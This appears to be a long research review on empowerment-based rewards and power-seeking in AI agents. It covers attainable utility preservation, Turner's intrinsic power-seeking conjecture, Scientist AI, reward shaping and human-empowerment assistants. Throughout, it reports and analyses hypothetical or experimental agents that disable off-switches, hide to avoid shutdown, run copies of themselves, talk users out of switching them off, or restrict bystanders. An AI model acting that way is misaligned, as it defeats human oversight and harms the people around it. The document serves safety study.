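The paper explains why penalizing empowerment wouldn't quite work. A button that cuts the power to a million homes adds only one bit of empowerment, because the agent either presses it or doesn't. But a person nearby who writes down everything the agent does gives it maximum empowerment. Suppose the agent can see the notes and has five buttons connected to nothing. Ten presses can produce nearly ten million different records, or 23.2 bits. The penalty would therefore treat the notepad as 23 times worse than the blackout button. It could also lead an agent to smash a vase now to remove the option of smashing it later.

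The same examples weaken the case against *rewarding* empowerment. Empowerment measures how precisely an agent controls what happens, not how much harm it does, so more bits don't necessarily mean more danger. An agent that maximises empowerment has no special reason to seek control of power stations, and might gain more from a large supply of paper. But if the lamp and the electricity grid are each worth one bit, the agent has no reason to prefer the lamp, and it would gain from controlling both. The arguments about shutdown and interference also still apply, because neither relies on the agent's control being harmful. For example, switching off the agent with the notepad still reduces its empowerment from 23.2 bits to zero.

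Other researchers have found further problems with using empowerment for safety. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) observes that an agent maximising empowerment would avoid irreversible side effects but would also have an incentive to interfere with its surroundings. Penalising only *losses* of empowerment would miss some side effects. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds that empowerment can jump abruptly with the designer's arbitrary choice of horizon. If a robot is ten steps from a control panel with a thousand settings, the settings add nothing to its empowerment over ten steps, but they all count over eleven.

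### Attainable utility preservation

A better penalty would measure what the agent could achieve, not how many outcomes it could tell apart. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) built one in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*. They expected designers to get reward functions wrong and correct them later, and they wanted to keep the agent from ruining anything in the meantime. Nobody knows the corrected goal in advance, but an action such as breaking expensive equipment interferes with many goals. An agent that stays about as able as before to pursue a range of other goals will therefore probably still be able to pursue the right one.

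The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could still collect for that goal, with later rewards discounted, if it took action a in state s. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The penalty is the total change in these values compared with doing nothing:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

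R is the ordinary task reward, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. Dividing by the total the agent could achieve after doing nothing keeps the penalty on a sensible scale.

Suppose a robot has to move a box, and its auxiliary goals are to display a vase, to keep the floor clean and to stand by the window. With invented values and λ = 0.67, the researchers' default, its choice looks like this:

| Action | Vase | Floor | Window | Penalty | Task reward | R_AUP |
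| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Push through, breaking the vase | 0 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 1.0 | 0.71 |
| Go round the vase | 10 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.88 |
| Take a master key and use another door | 14 | 14 | 14 | 12 | 1.0 | 0.73 |

The robot goes round the vase. It also leaves the master key alone. The key would make it better at everything, but the formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses.

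Turner and his co-authors penalise gains as well as losses to discourage the robot from avoiding shutdown. If the robot predicts that someone will switch it off if it does nothing, then hiding in the factory raises its ability to pursue every auxiliary goal. A penalty on losses alone would not apply to hiding. Penalising the absolute change makes avoiding shutdown one of the most heavily penalised things the robot can do, whereas an empowerment reward creates the opposite incentive.

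The researchers tested the method in five small gridworlds. In one, the agent could reach its goal faster by pushing a crate into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it. In another, it could reach the goal only by disabling its off-switch. A planning agent with the full penalty behaved as intended in all five, while an ordinary learner failed in three. When the researchers penalised only losses, the agent disabled the switch. The auxiliary goals didn't need careful design, since five randomly generated ones were enough.

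The off-switch test also exposed a weakness. A version that learned by trial and error, without a model of the world, disabled the switch. It had two steps to do so, and the formula compared disabling the switch now with waiting one step, after which the agent could still disable it. In the researchers' worked example, that comparison gives a penalty of 1, while a comparison with actual shutdown would have given 250 at the discount rate used in the experiments. The successful agent avoided the mistake by simulating nine steps ahead with a perfect model, which real agents don't have.

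Later work made the method more practical. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) reports that a single randomly generated auxiliary goal was enough to avoid many side effects in larger simulated worlds, while only modestly reducing task performance. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) point out that the original formula gives no principled way to choose λ and no guarantee about how often the agent will cause harm. They adapt the penalty so that a group of overseers can supply the scores.

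A more basic criticism is that the penalty protects the agent's own options rather than other people's, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes. A robot that locks a door and keeps the key can still do almost everything it could before, even if a person is trapped on the other side.

The gridworld results show that an agent can complete a task while being penalized for gaining extra control, at least when the task requires little control. They are much weaker evidence about a job such as building up a company, which consists mostly of acquiring money, staff and influence. If the penalty's weight, λ, were high, the agent wouldn't do the job, and if it were low, the penalty wouldn't restrain the agent much.

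### Seeking power for its own sake

Jobs of that kind raised a different worry for Alex Turner, the first author of the 2019 paper. In a 2024 essay on his site, he argued that AI agents may come to want power for its own sake even if nobody rewards them for it.

Turner argues that people will train AI systems to complete tasks autonomously and reliably, and that many tasks involve gaining some form of power, such as money, computing resources or access to accounts. Whenever an agent succeeds this way, training reinforces the parts of the network that produced the behaviour. After enough different tasks, those parts may push the agent to gain power in general, including for itself. Turner compares this to sycophancy in chatbots. Flattery earns approval on many questions, so training may produce a general tendency to flatter.

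In a mild case, the agent reserves slightly more computing power than it needs as a precaution, and no single decision looks suspicious. In a serious case, the agent pays to run a copy of itself elsewhere and explains that this will help it serve the user. The agent may do either without a grand plan, and may even care about the user.

Seeking power for its own sake would be worse than seeking it as a means, because an agent that wants power only as a means often has reasons to stop. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out several in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*. For power to be worth seeking as a means, the agent must care about outcomes far enough ahead to have time to gain the power and use it. If it has ten minutes to finish a piece of code, breaking into extra computers may not be worth the trouble. It must also prefer trying for power to behaving, given the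 chance of failure and any reluctance about the steps involved. Designers can work on each of these conditions, for instance by giving agents short tasks or making resources hard to steal. When power is the goal itself, some of these protections weaken. The agent benefits as soon as it has the power, so it doesn't need time to use it, and finishing the task doesn't remove the motive.

In the comments on *Intrinsic Power Seeking*, the essayist Gwern doubted that intrinsic power-seeking differs from the instrumental kind. He argued that any sensible agent that might face all kinds of tasks would keep some savings or buy a bit of spare computing power, and that an agent that never did so would be useless. He also asked why it matters if some component of the network "intrinsically" wants power, since muscles fire in response to nerve signals and nobody calls that a goal. Turner's reply, as another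 commenter paraphrased it, was that he meant the whole agent, whose reinforced parts push it toward power directly rather than as a step in some larger plan.

Gwern is right that the two motives look the same in most situations. They lead to different behaviour when the agent knows that more power won't help. An agent that buys spare capacity as insurance should stop once it learns that the job can't use any more, while an agent that wants capacity for its own sake should keep buying. Ordinary training rarely distinguishes between the two. Turner points out that rewarding good results, or approving each step of the work, reinforces both motives whenever the task calls for power. He instead favours feedback that depends on the network's internal activity.

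His argument is a conjecture about training, and he doesn't test it in the essay. In the version he posted on the Alignment Forum, he claims only "a decent chance" that agents will want power for themselves. If he is right, a control reward is an especially bad idea, because it would reinforce on every task the tendency he expects to arise by accident. Removing the reward after training might not remove the tendency. But if ordinary task rewards can produce the same motive, leaving out the control reward is not enough to prevent it.

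### Scientist AI

A more radical response is to build systems that don't pursue outcomes at all. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, which would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. The paper argues that people risk losing control of an AI system only if it has all three ingredients of agency: intelligence, the ability to act, and goals. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and would only answer questions with probabilities.

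The system would have two parts. A *world model* generates theories about what causes what, and gives more weight to those that predict the data well and to those that take fewer bits to state. Each extra bit halves a theory's starting weight, so a theory that needs ten more bits than its rival starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight. An *inference machine* then takes a question and a possible answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is true by averaging over the theories.

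Bengio and his co-authors hope to make a system competent while keeping its knowledge separate from preferences. The rules of Go fit on a page, though playing well is extremely hard, and a program given those rules can generate unlimited practice games. They hope to do something similar for the world by learning a compact model from real data, then training the inference machine largely on examples that the model generates. They also want the system to distinguish "someone wrote this" from "this is true". A model trained to continue human writing may imitate human motives as well as human knowledge, and *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that this could explain why some AI systems have broken safety rules to protect other AIs.

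Scientist AI's training is supposed to give it no reason to influence anything. A reinforcement learner can get more reward by changing the world, but Scientist AI would learn from a fixed set of data and could improve its score only by changing its own parameters. A later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), makes this precise with a condition called *consequence-invariance*. The condition holds if shuffling which consequences follow from which predictions would never change how training updates the predictor. Training then can't directly favour predictions for their effects. The paper uses this condition to motivate its bound on the probability of harm, but the bound also assumes that dangerous predictors don't become much more common during training than they were at the start. That assumption is more plausible, though not guaranteed, when training doesn't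 directly select for danger.

Bengio and his co-authors acknowledge several ways agency could return. A forecast about an election can change the result, and if several forecasts would each come true once published, the system would in effect be choosing among them. They suggest asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer. A user could also turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next, carrying out the answer and reporting what happened. They would have a second copy of the system screen questions and answers for danger, but they concede that technical measures alone can't prevent misuse.

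### Can a system that doesn't act do the work?

The obvious reply is that people want AI to do things. Carlsmith notes that companies are trying to build good personal assistants and employees, and that tasks such as running a company require planning and acting over long periods. But he also thinks that AI systems without the dangerous combination of traits could do a lot of useful intellectual work.

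Experiments require action, so even science, which looks like the best case for a system that only predicts, needs more than prediction. Bengio and colleagues would have the AI choose the experiments and people carry them out or simulate them. The AI would favour experiments likely to tell its competing theories apart, as measured by the mutual information between theories and outcomes. Empowerment is instead based on the mutual information between actions and outcomes, and the two measures can differ completely. A lamp switch that everyone already understands gives one bit of control, but nobody learns anything by pressing it. A researcher may learn a great deal from testing an unfamiliar drug before she can control anything with it. This partly answers the argument that learners discover causes by gaining control, since a system could choose informative interventions without valuing the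 control they bring.

Keeping people in the loop makes research slower, and some developers have already built more autonomous systems. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes AI systems connected to automated laboratories that propose experiments, run them, process the results and start again. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) reports on an autonomous system that does research from the first idea to the finished paper. One of the system's papers passed peer review at a workshop of a major machine learning conference. These systems show that there is demand for AI that acts, and that a developer who relies on people to carry out the work may fall behind one who doesn't.

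A system that only gives advice can still affect who is in control. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) analyses how a person can lose control to an AI adviser that is optimising for something else. Scientist AI is meant to avoid this by not optimising for any outcome, so even if it never acts directly, its safety depends on whether training achieved that.

Scientist AI is not yet proof that general competence is possible without valuing control. In 2025, Bengio and his co-authors wrote that researchers had tried its inference methods only with short theories in particular fields, and had yet to show how the methods would scale. They also plan for the possibility that people will build agents anyway. In that case, people would use Scientist AI to estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause harm, and to block the action if the risk is too high.

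Demand for agents makes them hard to replace with predictors, but it doesn't show that agents need a control reward. A laboratory robot has to move samples and operate instruments, but its designers can reward it for running the chosen experiment correctly without rewarding it for how many other experiments it could run.

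## Keeping the drive but limiting it, or aiming it at people's control

A designer may accept that information about control helps an agent learn, and also that a permanent reward for control gives the agent a reason to seek power. Two kinds of proposal try to keep the benefit without the harm. One uses control to guide training but arranges the reward so that control doesn't become a lasting goal. The other keeps the reward permanently and calculates it from people's options instead of the machine's own. (Designers can also restrict a control reward to a few chosen variables, or penalise influence.)

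### Paying for changes in control

The robot with the parcel scored higher by staying at the centre of the grid because it received its bonus, β · E(s), at every step. If the designer instead rewards *changes* in empowerment, the robot gains a bonus when it moves from the corner to the centre and loses that bonus when it goes back.

Reinforcement learning researchers call this *potential-based reward shaping*. The designer chooses a function Φ(s), the potential, which gives every state a score. Each time the agent moves from s to s′, the designer adds this bonus to the task reward:

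F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that this bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever the task. The reason is that the bonuses cancel. Along a path of T steps they add up to

Σ γᵗ ( γ Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) ) = γᵀ Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the path never ends, the first term on the right shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. That depends on where the agent started, not on what it did, so the bonus shifts every policy's total by the same amount.

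The five-by-five grid shows the cancellation at work. Let Φ be one-step empowerment and γ be 0.99, and start the robot at the centre:

| What the robot does | Bonus over the first four steps | Bonus over all later steps | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stays at the centre | −0.09 | −2.23 | −2.32 |
| Goes to the middle of an edge and waits | −0.40 | −1.92 | −2.32 |
| Goes to the corner and waits | −0.80 | −1.52 | −2.32 |

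Walking to the corner reduces the robot's reward at first. But a robot that stands still loses reward equal to one per cent of its current empowerment at every step, which is 0.023 at the centre and 0.016 in the corner. Over time, the smaller losses in the corner exactly make up for the reward lost on the walk. The bonus therefore gives the robot no reason to hold on to the parcel.

The incentive to avoid shutdown disappears too. If somebody switches off a robot at the centre, it receives a penalty of 2.32 at once and nothing afterwards. If it stays on, it receives a penalty of 0.023 at every step for ever, which also adds up to 2.32 after discounting. With the permanent bonus, the robot lost about 232 in reward by being shut down. The two penalties are equal only if the designer penalises the robot for its lost options at the moment of shutdown and training counts that final step.

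The bonus does change how soon the robot gets feedback. A robot that hasn't yet found any task reward learns after a single step whether it has gained or lost options, which may help it find the task reward sooner. Once it has mastered the task, it values control only as a means. That can still be a lot of control, since the shaped robot will take the master key if that is the best way to deliver parcels.

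Potential-based shaping can help a learner pursue some other goal faster, but because of the cancellation it can't guide a learner that has no tasks yet. That was the case where the argument for a control reward was strongest. If the task reward is zero everywhere, every policy earns the same total, and a learner that plans far enough ahead has no reason to prefer the centre to the corner.

### Bonuses that run out

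Many intrinsic rewards don't fit this formula because they depend on what the agent has already experienced. For example, a room is new only the first time the agent enters it. An agent that estimates its empowerment from a learned model has the same problem, because its estimate for a given room changes as the model improves.

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) extends the theory to such rewards by treating the agent's entire history as part of its state. This makes the problem a *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process*, or BAMDP, in which the value of the agent's situation has two parts. The value of opportunity is what its physical position would be worth if it had learned nothing, and the value of information is what its knowledge adds. Exploring an empty part of a maze has positive information value because it leaves the agent a smaller area to search, while watching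 television static has none.

By this analysis, empowerment reflects both parts. Lidayan and her co-authors write it as H(a | s) − H(a | s, s′), where a is the action. The first term rewards trying varied actions, which tends to produce information. The second penalises states where the outcome no longer depends on the action, as when a predator has caught the agent. This would explain why, in earlier experiments by Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Rezende, agents driven by empowerment sometimes hid in a tiny corner instead of going to the middle of the room.

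Lidayan and colleagues prove that when a system is learning *how to learn*, a bonus is certain to preserve the best learning algorithm if and only if it has the form γΦ(h′) − Φ(h), where Φ is the potential and h is the history so far. For an ordinary agent learning one task, they prove that the bonus eventually stops mattering if the potential also never falls and has an upper limit. Such a potential must eventually stop rising by any noticeable amount, and from then on the bonus can't make a bad policy look noticeably better than a good one.

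They illustrate this with 100 levers, only one of which pays. The potential is the number of different levers the agent has tried. With a bonus based on this potential, the agent tried more levers than it did without one, then settled on the lever that paid. An agent with a permanent bonus for varied behaviour kept switching between the paying lever and the others.

Their larger experiment used Mountain Car, a standard test in which a weak car sits in a valley and has to rock back and forth to reach a flag on the hill. The researchers compared three bonuses, with ten training runs for each:

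| Bonus | What the agent learned |
| --- | --- |
| Distance from the valley floor, paid at every step | To avoid the flag and go on collecting the bonus |
| Change in distance from the valley floor | The right behaviour, but no faster than without a bonus |
| Increase in the greatest distance so far | The right behaviour, and sooner |

The middle row shows that using empowerment as a potential can fail to help learning, even though the bonus doesn't harm the final policy. The researchers suspect that the bonus failed to help because the car loses it whenever it rolls downhill, which it must do to build up speed. A robot whose task lies beyond a narrow corridor would face the same problem, since entering the corridor reduces its options.

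Empowerment itself rises and falls, so it doesn't meet the condition for an ordinary agent. A designer could instead use the highest empowerment the agent has reached so far. On the grid, a robot that starts in the corner would then earn 0.74 bits for reaching the interior (ignoring the discount) and little more. But an open-ended learner may never reach a ceiling. If every new tool raises its highest empowerment, it keeps receiving the bonus and the guarantee no longer applies.

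### Fading the bonus, and what may remain

A cruder method is to give the agent the ordinary bonus, β · E(s), and reduce β to zero during training. In the parcel example, staying at the centre is the best policy until β falls below about 0.13, after which delivering the parcel is best. Before that point the bonus does not cancel out, so the agent may spend much of its training getting better at the wrong behaviour, which training on the task reward must then undo.

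Both methods guarantee something about the *best* policy under the final reward, but real training usually stops short of that policy. With potential-based shaping, the bonus shifts every policy's total by the same amount, so an agent that falls two points short of the best shaped score also falls two points short of the best task score. But two agents with nearly the same score can still differ a lot in how much control they take, if taking it barely lowers the score. Suppose two routes to the corner are equally short, and one passes a cupboard of spare keys. Taking the keys doesn't lower the task score, so the task reward never corrects a robot that learned to take them while the bonus was high.

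A network trained to collect options in thousands of situations may keep doing so in environments where its designers never tested it, even if it behaved perfectly in their tests. This is a version of Alex Turner's conjecture that rewards strengthen whatever produced the rewarded behaviour. The experiments in *BAMDP Shaping* measure how well agents do at the task they trained on, so they don't show whether such a habit persists. The theorems rule out a lasting *incentive* to seek control, which is an advantage over a permanent bonus, but the network could still be disposed to seek it.

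### Rewarding the machine for a person's options

Jacob Cannell's main proposal is to keep the empowerment reward but have it measure a person's empowerment instead of the AI's own. His system would predict how the future might unfold, locate a person in those predictions, estimate how much that person could bring about, and choose the action with the highest estimate. A selfish system would run the same calculation for itself. Cannell argues that the two designs are therefore very similar, and that most progress on one also applies to the other.

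The formal difference between seeking one's own control and seeking another's can be tiny. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) define an egoistic agent as one that picks the action that maximises its own empowerment, and an altruistic agent as one that maximises the empowerment of another agent, chosen by the designer. In their simulations of two pendulums joined by a tendon, egoistic agents cooperated when they were about equally strong, but when one was stronger, it came to dominate the other.

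The altruistic version is attractive because the helper doesn't need to infer what the person wants. The usual approach to assistance is to infer a person's goal from what she does and then help her reach it, but people make mistakes, change their minds and have goals that the designer never listed. Cannell argues from instrumental convergence that a machine that increases a person's health, wealth and knowledge will help her reach her goals even if it hasn't identified them. He concludes that a safe AI system doesn't need a detailed model of human values, though in later discussion he suggested using learned values for people's short-term wishes and empowerment for the long term.

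Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE* (short for "assistance via empowerment"), tested the idea on a small scale. Their helper's reward has two parts:

R = R_original + c · E_human(s)

R_original covers general requirements, such as not bumping into things, and c sets the weight of the person's empowerment.

In their first experiment, a simulated person on a grid tried to walk to a goal while heavy blocks boxed her in. The helper could move the blocks but couldn't see the goal. The researchers compared the empowerment reward with helpers that guessed the goal from a list of candidates, and ran 100 trials of each. The table gives the share of trials in which the person reached her goal:

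| Where the blocks trapped the person | Guessing from two candidates, goal included | Guessing from two candidates, goal missing | Guessing among all cells | Person's empowerment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In a corner | 100% | 92% | 90% | 100% |
| In the centre | 100% | 55% | 50% | 100% |

The helpers that guessed the person's goal failed by putting a block on top of the real one. The person then stood beside the block and waited, so the helper learned nothing new. The empowerment helper avoided this problem but was slower. When the blocks trapped the person in the centre, she needed 4.8 steps on average with the empowerment helper, compared with 2.57 with a helper that had a short list of possible goals that included the real one. If a helper can work out what someone wants, acting on it is better than giving her more options.

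Du and colleagues then recruited 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a difficult game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site with three thrusters. A copilot could override the player's commands but couldn't see the site. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with one that also received an empowerment bonus. They agreed more strongly that the second copilot made parts of the task easier. They also rated it higher for leaving them in control, but that difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions asked.

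It isn't clear that this copilot was aimed at the *player's* control. Exact empowerment was too slow to compute, so the researchers simulated ten random flights from each position and measured how widely the end points varied. That spread indicates how easy the craft is to steer, whether the player or the copilot is steering. When they set the weight c too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered instead of letting the player land.

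### Scaling up with effective empowerment

Counting or simulating possible outcomes becomes impractical in large worlds. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by using effective empowerment, the control a person's actual behaviour exerts. In each situation, it is measured as the mutual information between the person's current action and the state a random number of steps later. The helper's objective is the discounted sum of these measurements over time, so it has reason to act now in ways that increase the person's influence later.

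The method estimates how many times more likely a future state becomes once the person's latest action is known. A neural network can learn this ratio by training to distinguish states that followed an action from states drawn from elsewhere. If an action makes no difference to the future, the network can't distinguish them, so the ratio stays near one and its logarithm near zero. The helper needs no model of the person's goals. The method outperformed earlier ones on a harder version of the block-moving task, and it also worked in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen.

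Myers and his co-authors also prove a link between effective empowerment and what people want. With a long enough horizon, it gives a lower bound on the square of the average reward the person achieves. The theorem assumes that the person usually picks better actions over worse ones, that every state remains reachable, and that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states. The last assumption is demanding because, in a kitchen, it would make every arrangement of the spoons as likely a goal as a finished meal.

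Because the method uses people's actual behaviour, a person who always does the same thing in a given situation has zero effective empowerment there, whatever the helper does. The method therefore depends on some variety in how people act, and it may have little to offer someone who knows exactly what she wants and goes straight for it.

### Options that nobody wants

People want outcomes as well as options, and getting an outcome often uses up options. A helper that maximises a person's wealth has a reason to discourage her from spending it. When a reader raised this problem, Cannell accepted it and suggested matching the system's discount rate to the person's own, so that it would value the near future as much as she does. The hovering copilot behaved much like this helper, since landing leaves the player with nothing more to steer.

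A more serious problem is that empowerment also counts options a person doesn't care about. Another reader of Cannell's essay imagined a machine that forces someone to sit in front of a box. The box scrambles her actions and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Her influence would be enormous, but she couldn't use it to bring about anything she wanted.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved a formal version of this worry. In one of their examples, a person has three steps and one of four possible goals. A robot can either give her seven switches that don't help her reach any of her goals, or freeze the switches and let her move to whichever goal she likes.

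| What the robot provides | What the person can do | Her empowerment | Goals she can reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switchboard | Flip one of 7 switches or none, three times | log₂ 8³ = 9 bits | None |
| Access to the goals | Move to one of 4 goals at any of three steps, or not at all | log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits | All four |

A robot that maximises her empowerment will choose the switchboard. More switches or more time make its preference stronger, without limit.

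The paper then asks what a person's empowerment does say about her real power. It measures that power with a formula from Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham. For each goal g on a list of candidates, C(g) is the chance that the person would reach g if she tried, and her individual power is

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where an exponent ζ above 1 favours reliable success over uncertain success. A person who can certainly reach any of four goals has two bits of power. If she has only an even chance at each of them and ζ is 2, she has zero bits, the same as someone with one certain goal.

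The researchers place *goal revelation* between power and empowerment. It is the amount an observer could learn about which goal a person was pursuing. If she reliably gets what she wants, the observer can infer her goal from the outcome, so high power guarantees high revelation. Her goal can affect the outcome only through her actions, so revelation cannot exceed empowerment. A person with a lot of power must therefore have a fair amount of empowerment, though she can have a lot of empowerment without any power.

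Revelation isn't a safe substitute either. Suppose a person has two possible goals and reaches the one she pursues 90% of the time. An observer learns 0.9 bits about her goal from watching. If the robot switches the outcomes, so that pursuing either goal leads to the other, the observer still learns 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what she wants.

The examples are deliberately extreme, so the researchers also generated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states, in which every outcome was a possible goal and no controls were miswired. Even in these, the state with the most empowerment was also the one with the most revelation only 57.8% of the time. Empowerment seems to track power best when the things a person can change are the things she cares about, and the controls do what she expects. Myers and his co-authors assume conditions close to these, but a real helper would have to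 check that they hold.

Measuring power directly requires a list of goals, which brings back part of the problem that empowerment was meant to avoid. Ruiz-Serra and his co-authors note that a robot could exploit the choice of list, and they don't claim that any of their three measures is a safe objective on its own.

### The helper's own need for control

Cannell expects an altruistic system to need some reward for its own empowerment at the start, so that it learns to act effectively enough to help anyone. He also expects it to seek resources early on, for the same reason a selfish system would, and concedes that this would make the two hard to tell apart by what they say or do. If he is right, aiming the reward at people's empowerment postpones the question of whether the machine must value its own control.

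The small experiments suggest that a helper doesn't need a reward for its own control. Du and Myers trained helpers to move blocks, steady a spacecraft and share a kitchen, with a control reward based on the person's control rather than the helper's. But these tasks needed few skills. A helper that had to learn surgery or run a business might get no useful signal from a person's empowerment until it was already competent.

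How a helper treats its own off-switch would depend on how much it helps. Suppose a person can reach eight outcomes with the machine running and four without it. A working off-switch adds a ninth outcome and raises her empowerment by 0.17 bits, so the helper has a small reason not to disable it. But if she presses the switch, her empowerment falls to two bits. The helper does best if she can always switch it off but never does, so it has a reason to talk her out of pressing the switch. This incentive is weaker than that of a machine rewarded for its own control, but it grows as the help becomes more valuable.

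### People the helper doesn't work for

Most assistants will work for one person among many. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to the others. They simulated small worlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each walk to a goal that moves when they reach it, with boxes and walls in their way. The assistant is trained only to benefit the user. It is rewarded either for the user's empowerment over the next three steps or for helping with the goal it infers from her behaviour.

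The researchers generated 400 random layouts on a five-by-five grid, 100 for each of four levels of assistant ability. They counted a bystander as disempowered if she had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random.

| What the assistant can do | Bystander loses empowerment when the assistant maximises the user's empowerment | Bystander loses empowerment when the assistant infers the user's goal |
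| --- | --- | --- |
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Neither reward refers to harming the bystander. In one layout, an assistant that could only push boxes ended up on the bystander's goal and stayed there for the rest of the run. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left her there because the user's goal never appeared in that spot.

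The two kinds of assistant did about equally badly when they could move only the boxes next to them. When they could move any box, the empowerment assistant did far less damage. Yang and colleagues suspect that it seldom froze the bystander because its estimate of the user's empowerment already modeled the bystander as moving at random. The goal-inferring assistant may have treated her movements as interference. If this explanation is right, the 27% figure is low partly because of how the researchers estimated empowerment, and with a different estimate the assistant could freeze the bystander more often.

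The percentages count any loss, however small, so they measure how often bystanders lose control, not how much they lose. The comparison is with an assistant that acts randomly, so it also doesn't show how the bystander would have fared with no assistant. Still, under every condition, an assistant with no reward for its own control restricted another person's movements in at least a quarter of the layouts. Redirecting the drive toward one person's control can lead an assistant to exert power over other people on that person's behalf.

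An obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and her co-authors tried this on 110 layouts. In 106 of them, the original empowerment assistant had disempowered the bystander. The joint reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those cases and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer of her own goals. The researchers gave both people equal weight and note that there is no correct answer about whom to favour. The assistant would also have to know what actions each bystander can take, which becomes less realistic as the number of bystanders grows.

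## Does more control make an agent more competent?

When an agent's controls always work, having more options helps it once it learns what its task is. But real controls are unreliable, and some outcomes matter far more than others. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues proved that control still guarantees some benefit to later success in one class of worlds, and they found counterexamples outside it.

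### Empowered states are central

Each skill an agent can carry out from its current state gives a probability distribution over the places it might end up. Ji and her co-authors treat each distribution as a point and measure the distance between points with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They define the centre as the blend of these distributions whose distance to the farthest skill is smallest, and prove that this distance equals the state's potential empowerment. A state is highly empowered when its skills spread out widely around this centre.

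Suppose an agent has four skills, each of which reliably leads to a different room. An equal blend of these skills gives each room a probability of one quarter. Each skill is log₂(1/0.25) = 2 bits from that blend, so the agent has 2 bits of empowerment. Counting attempts gives the same number. An agent that picks skills at random needs four attempts on average to reach a particular room, while the right skill needs only one. Going from four attempts to one halves the number twice, and each halving counts as one bit.

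On an empty grid, the state that is central in this sense is also the middle of the map. The researchers added a key to show that the two can differ. Their agent starts at the bottom of a hallway in a five-by-five grid, and the key lies at the top. The agent needs the key to enter the areas on either side. An agent that maximises potential empowerment goes up the hallway, picks up the key, then returns to the middle square and stays there. Without the key, it could reach far fewer places from the same square.

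Doorways can be central too. In an eight-by-eight grid divided by a wall with one opening, the opening is the most empowered place over a long horizon, because choosing left or right there makes the most difference to where the agent ends up. Over a short horizon, the middle of each half also scores well.

### A guaranteed benefit

To connect control with competence, Ji and her co-authors suppose that an agent has already learned a set of skills. Someone then reveals how much reward each state carries, and the agent picks the skill with the highest expected reward. The rewards are random. Each state's reward comes independently from a bell curve centred on zero, so no state is more likely than another to be valuable. The theorem applies to worlds with a finite number of states:

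average reward of the best skill ≥ I(Z; S₊) / 2.02

Here I(Z; S₊) is the mutual information that defines effective empowerment. In the theorem, it is measured in *nats*, which use the natural logarithm instead of base 2, so one bit is about 0.69 nats.

Suppose the world has four states and the agent has four skills, each of which always leads to a different state. The mutual information is ln 4 = 1.39 nats, so the theorem guarantees an average reward of at least 0.69. The true average is about 2.06, because the researchers give the rewards a standard deviation of 2 in a four-state world, and the largest of four draws from a standard bell curve averages 1.03. An agent with no choice of outcome would average zero, so all of that reward comes from being able to choose.

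The proof has two steps. First, the best skill does at least as well as any one skill, and at least as well as a random mixture of all of them. The more a skill's outcomes differ from the mixture's, the more the agent gains on average from being able to choose the better of the two. Second, mutual information can be high only if the skills' outcomes differ from the mixture's.

The guarantee becomes less informative as the number of outcomes grows:

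| Distinct outcomes | Mutual information | Guaranteed average reward | True average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.69 nats | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1.39 nats | 0.69 | 2.06 |
| 8 | 2.08 nats | 1.03 | 4.03 |
| 16 | 2.77 nats | 1.37 | 7.06 |

(The true averages grow quickly partly because the researchers spread the rewards more widely in worlds with more states. They do this so that dividing every room on a map into two half-rooms doesn't change the result.)

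The theorem supports the view that a learner should value its options, in noisy worlds as well as predictable ones. But it assumes that the agent already has its skills and can tell which one is best for the new task, so it doesn't account for the effort of learning those skills.

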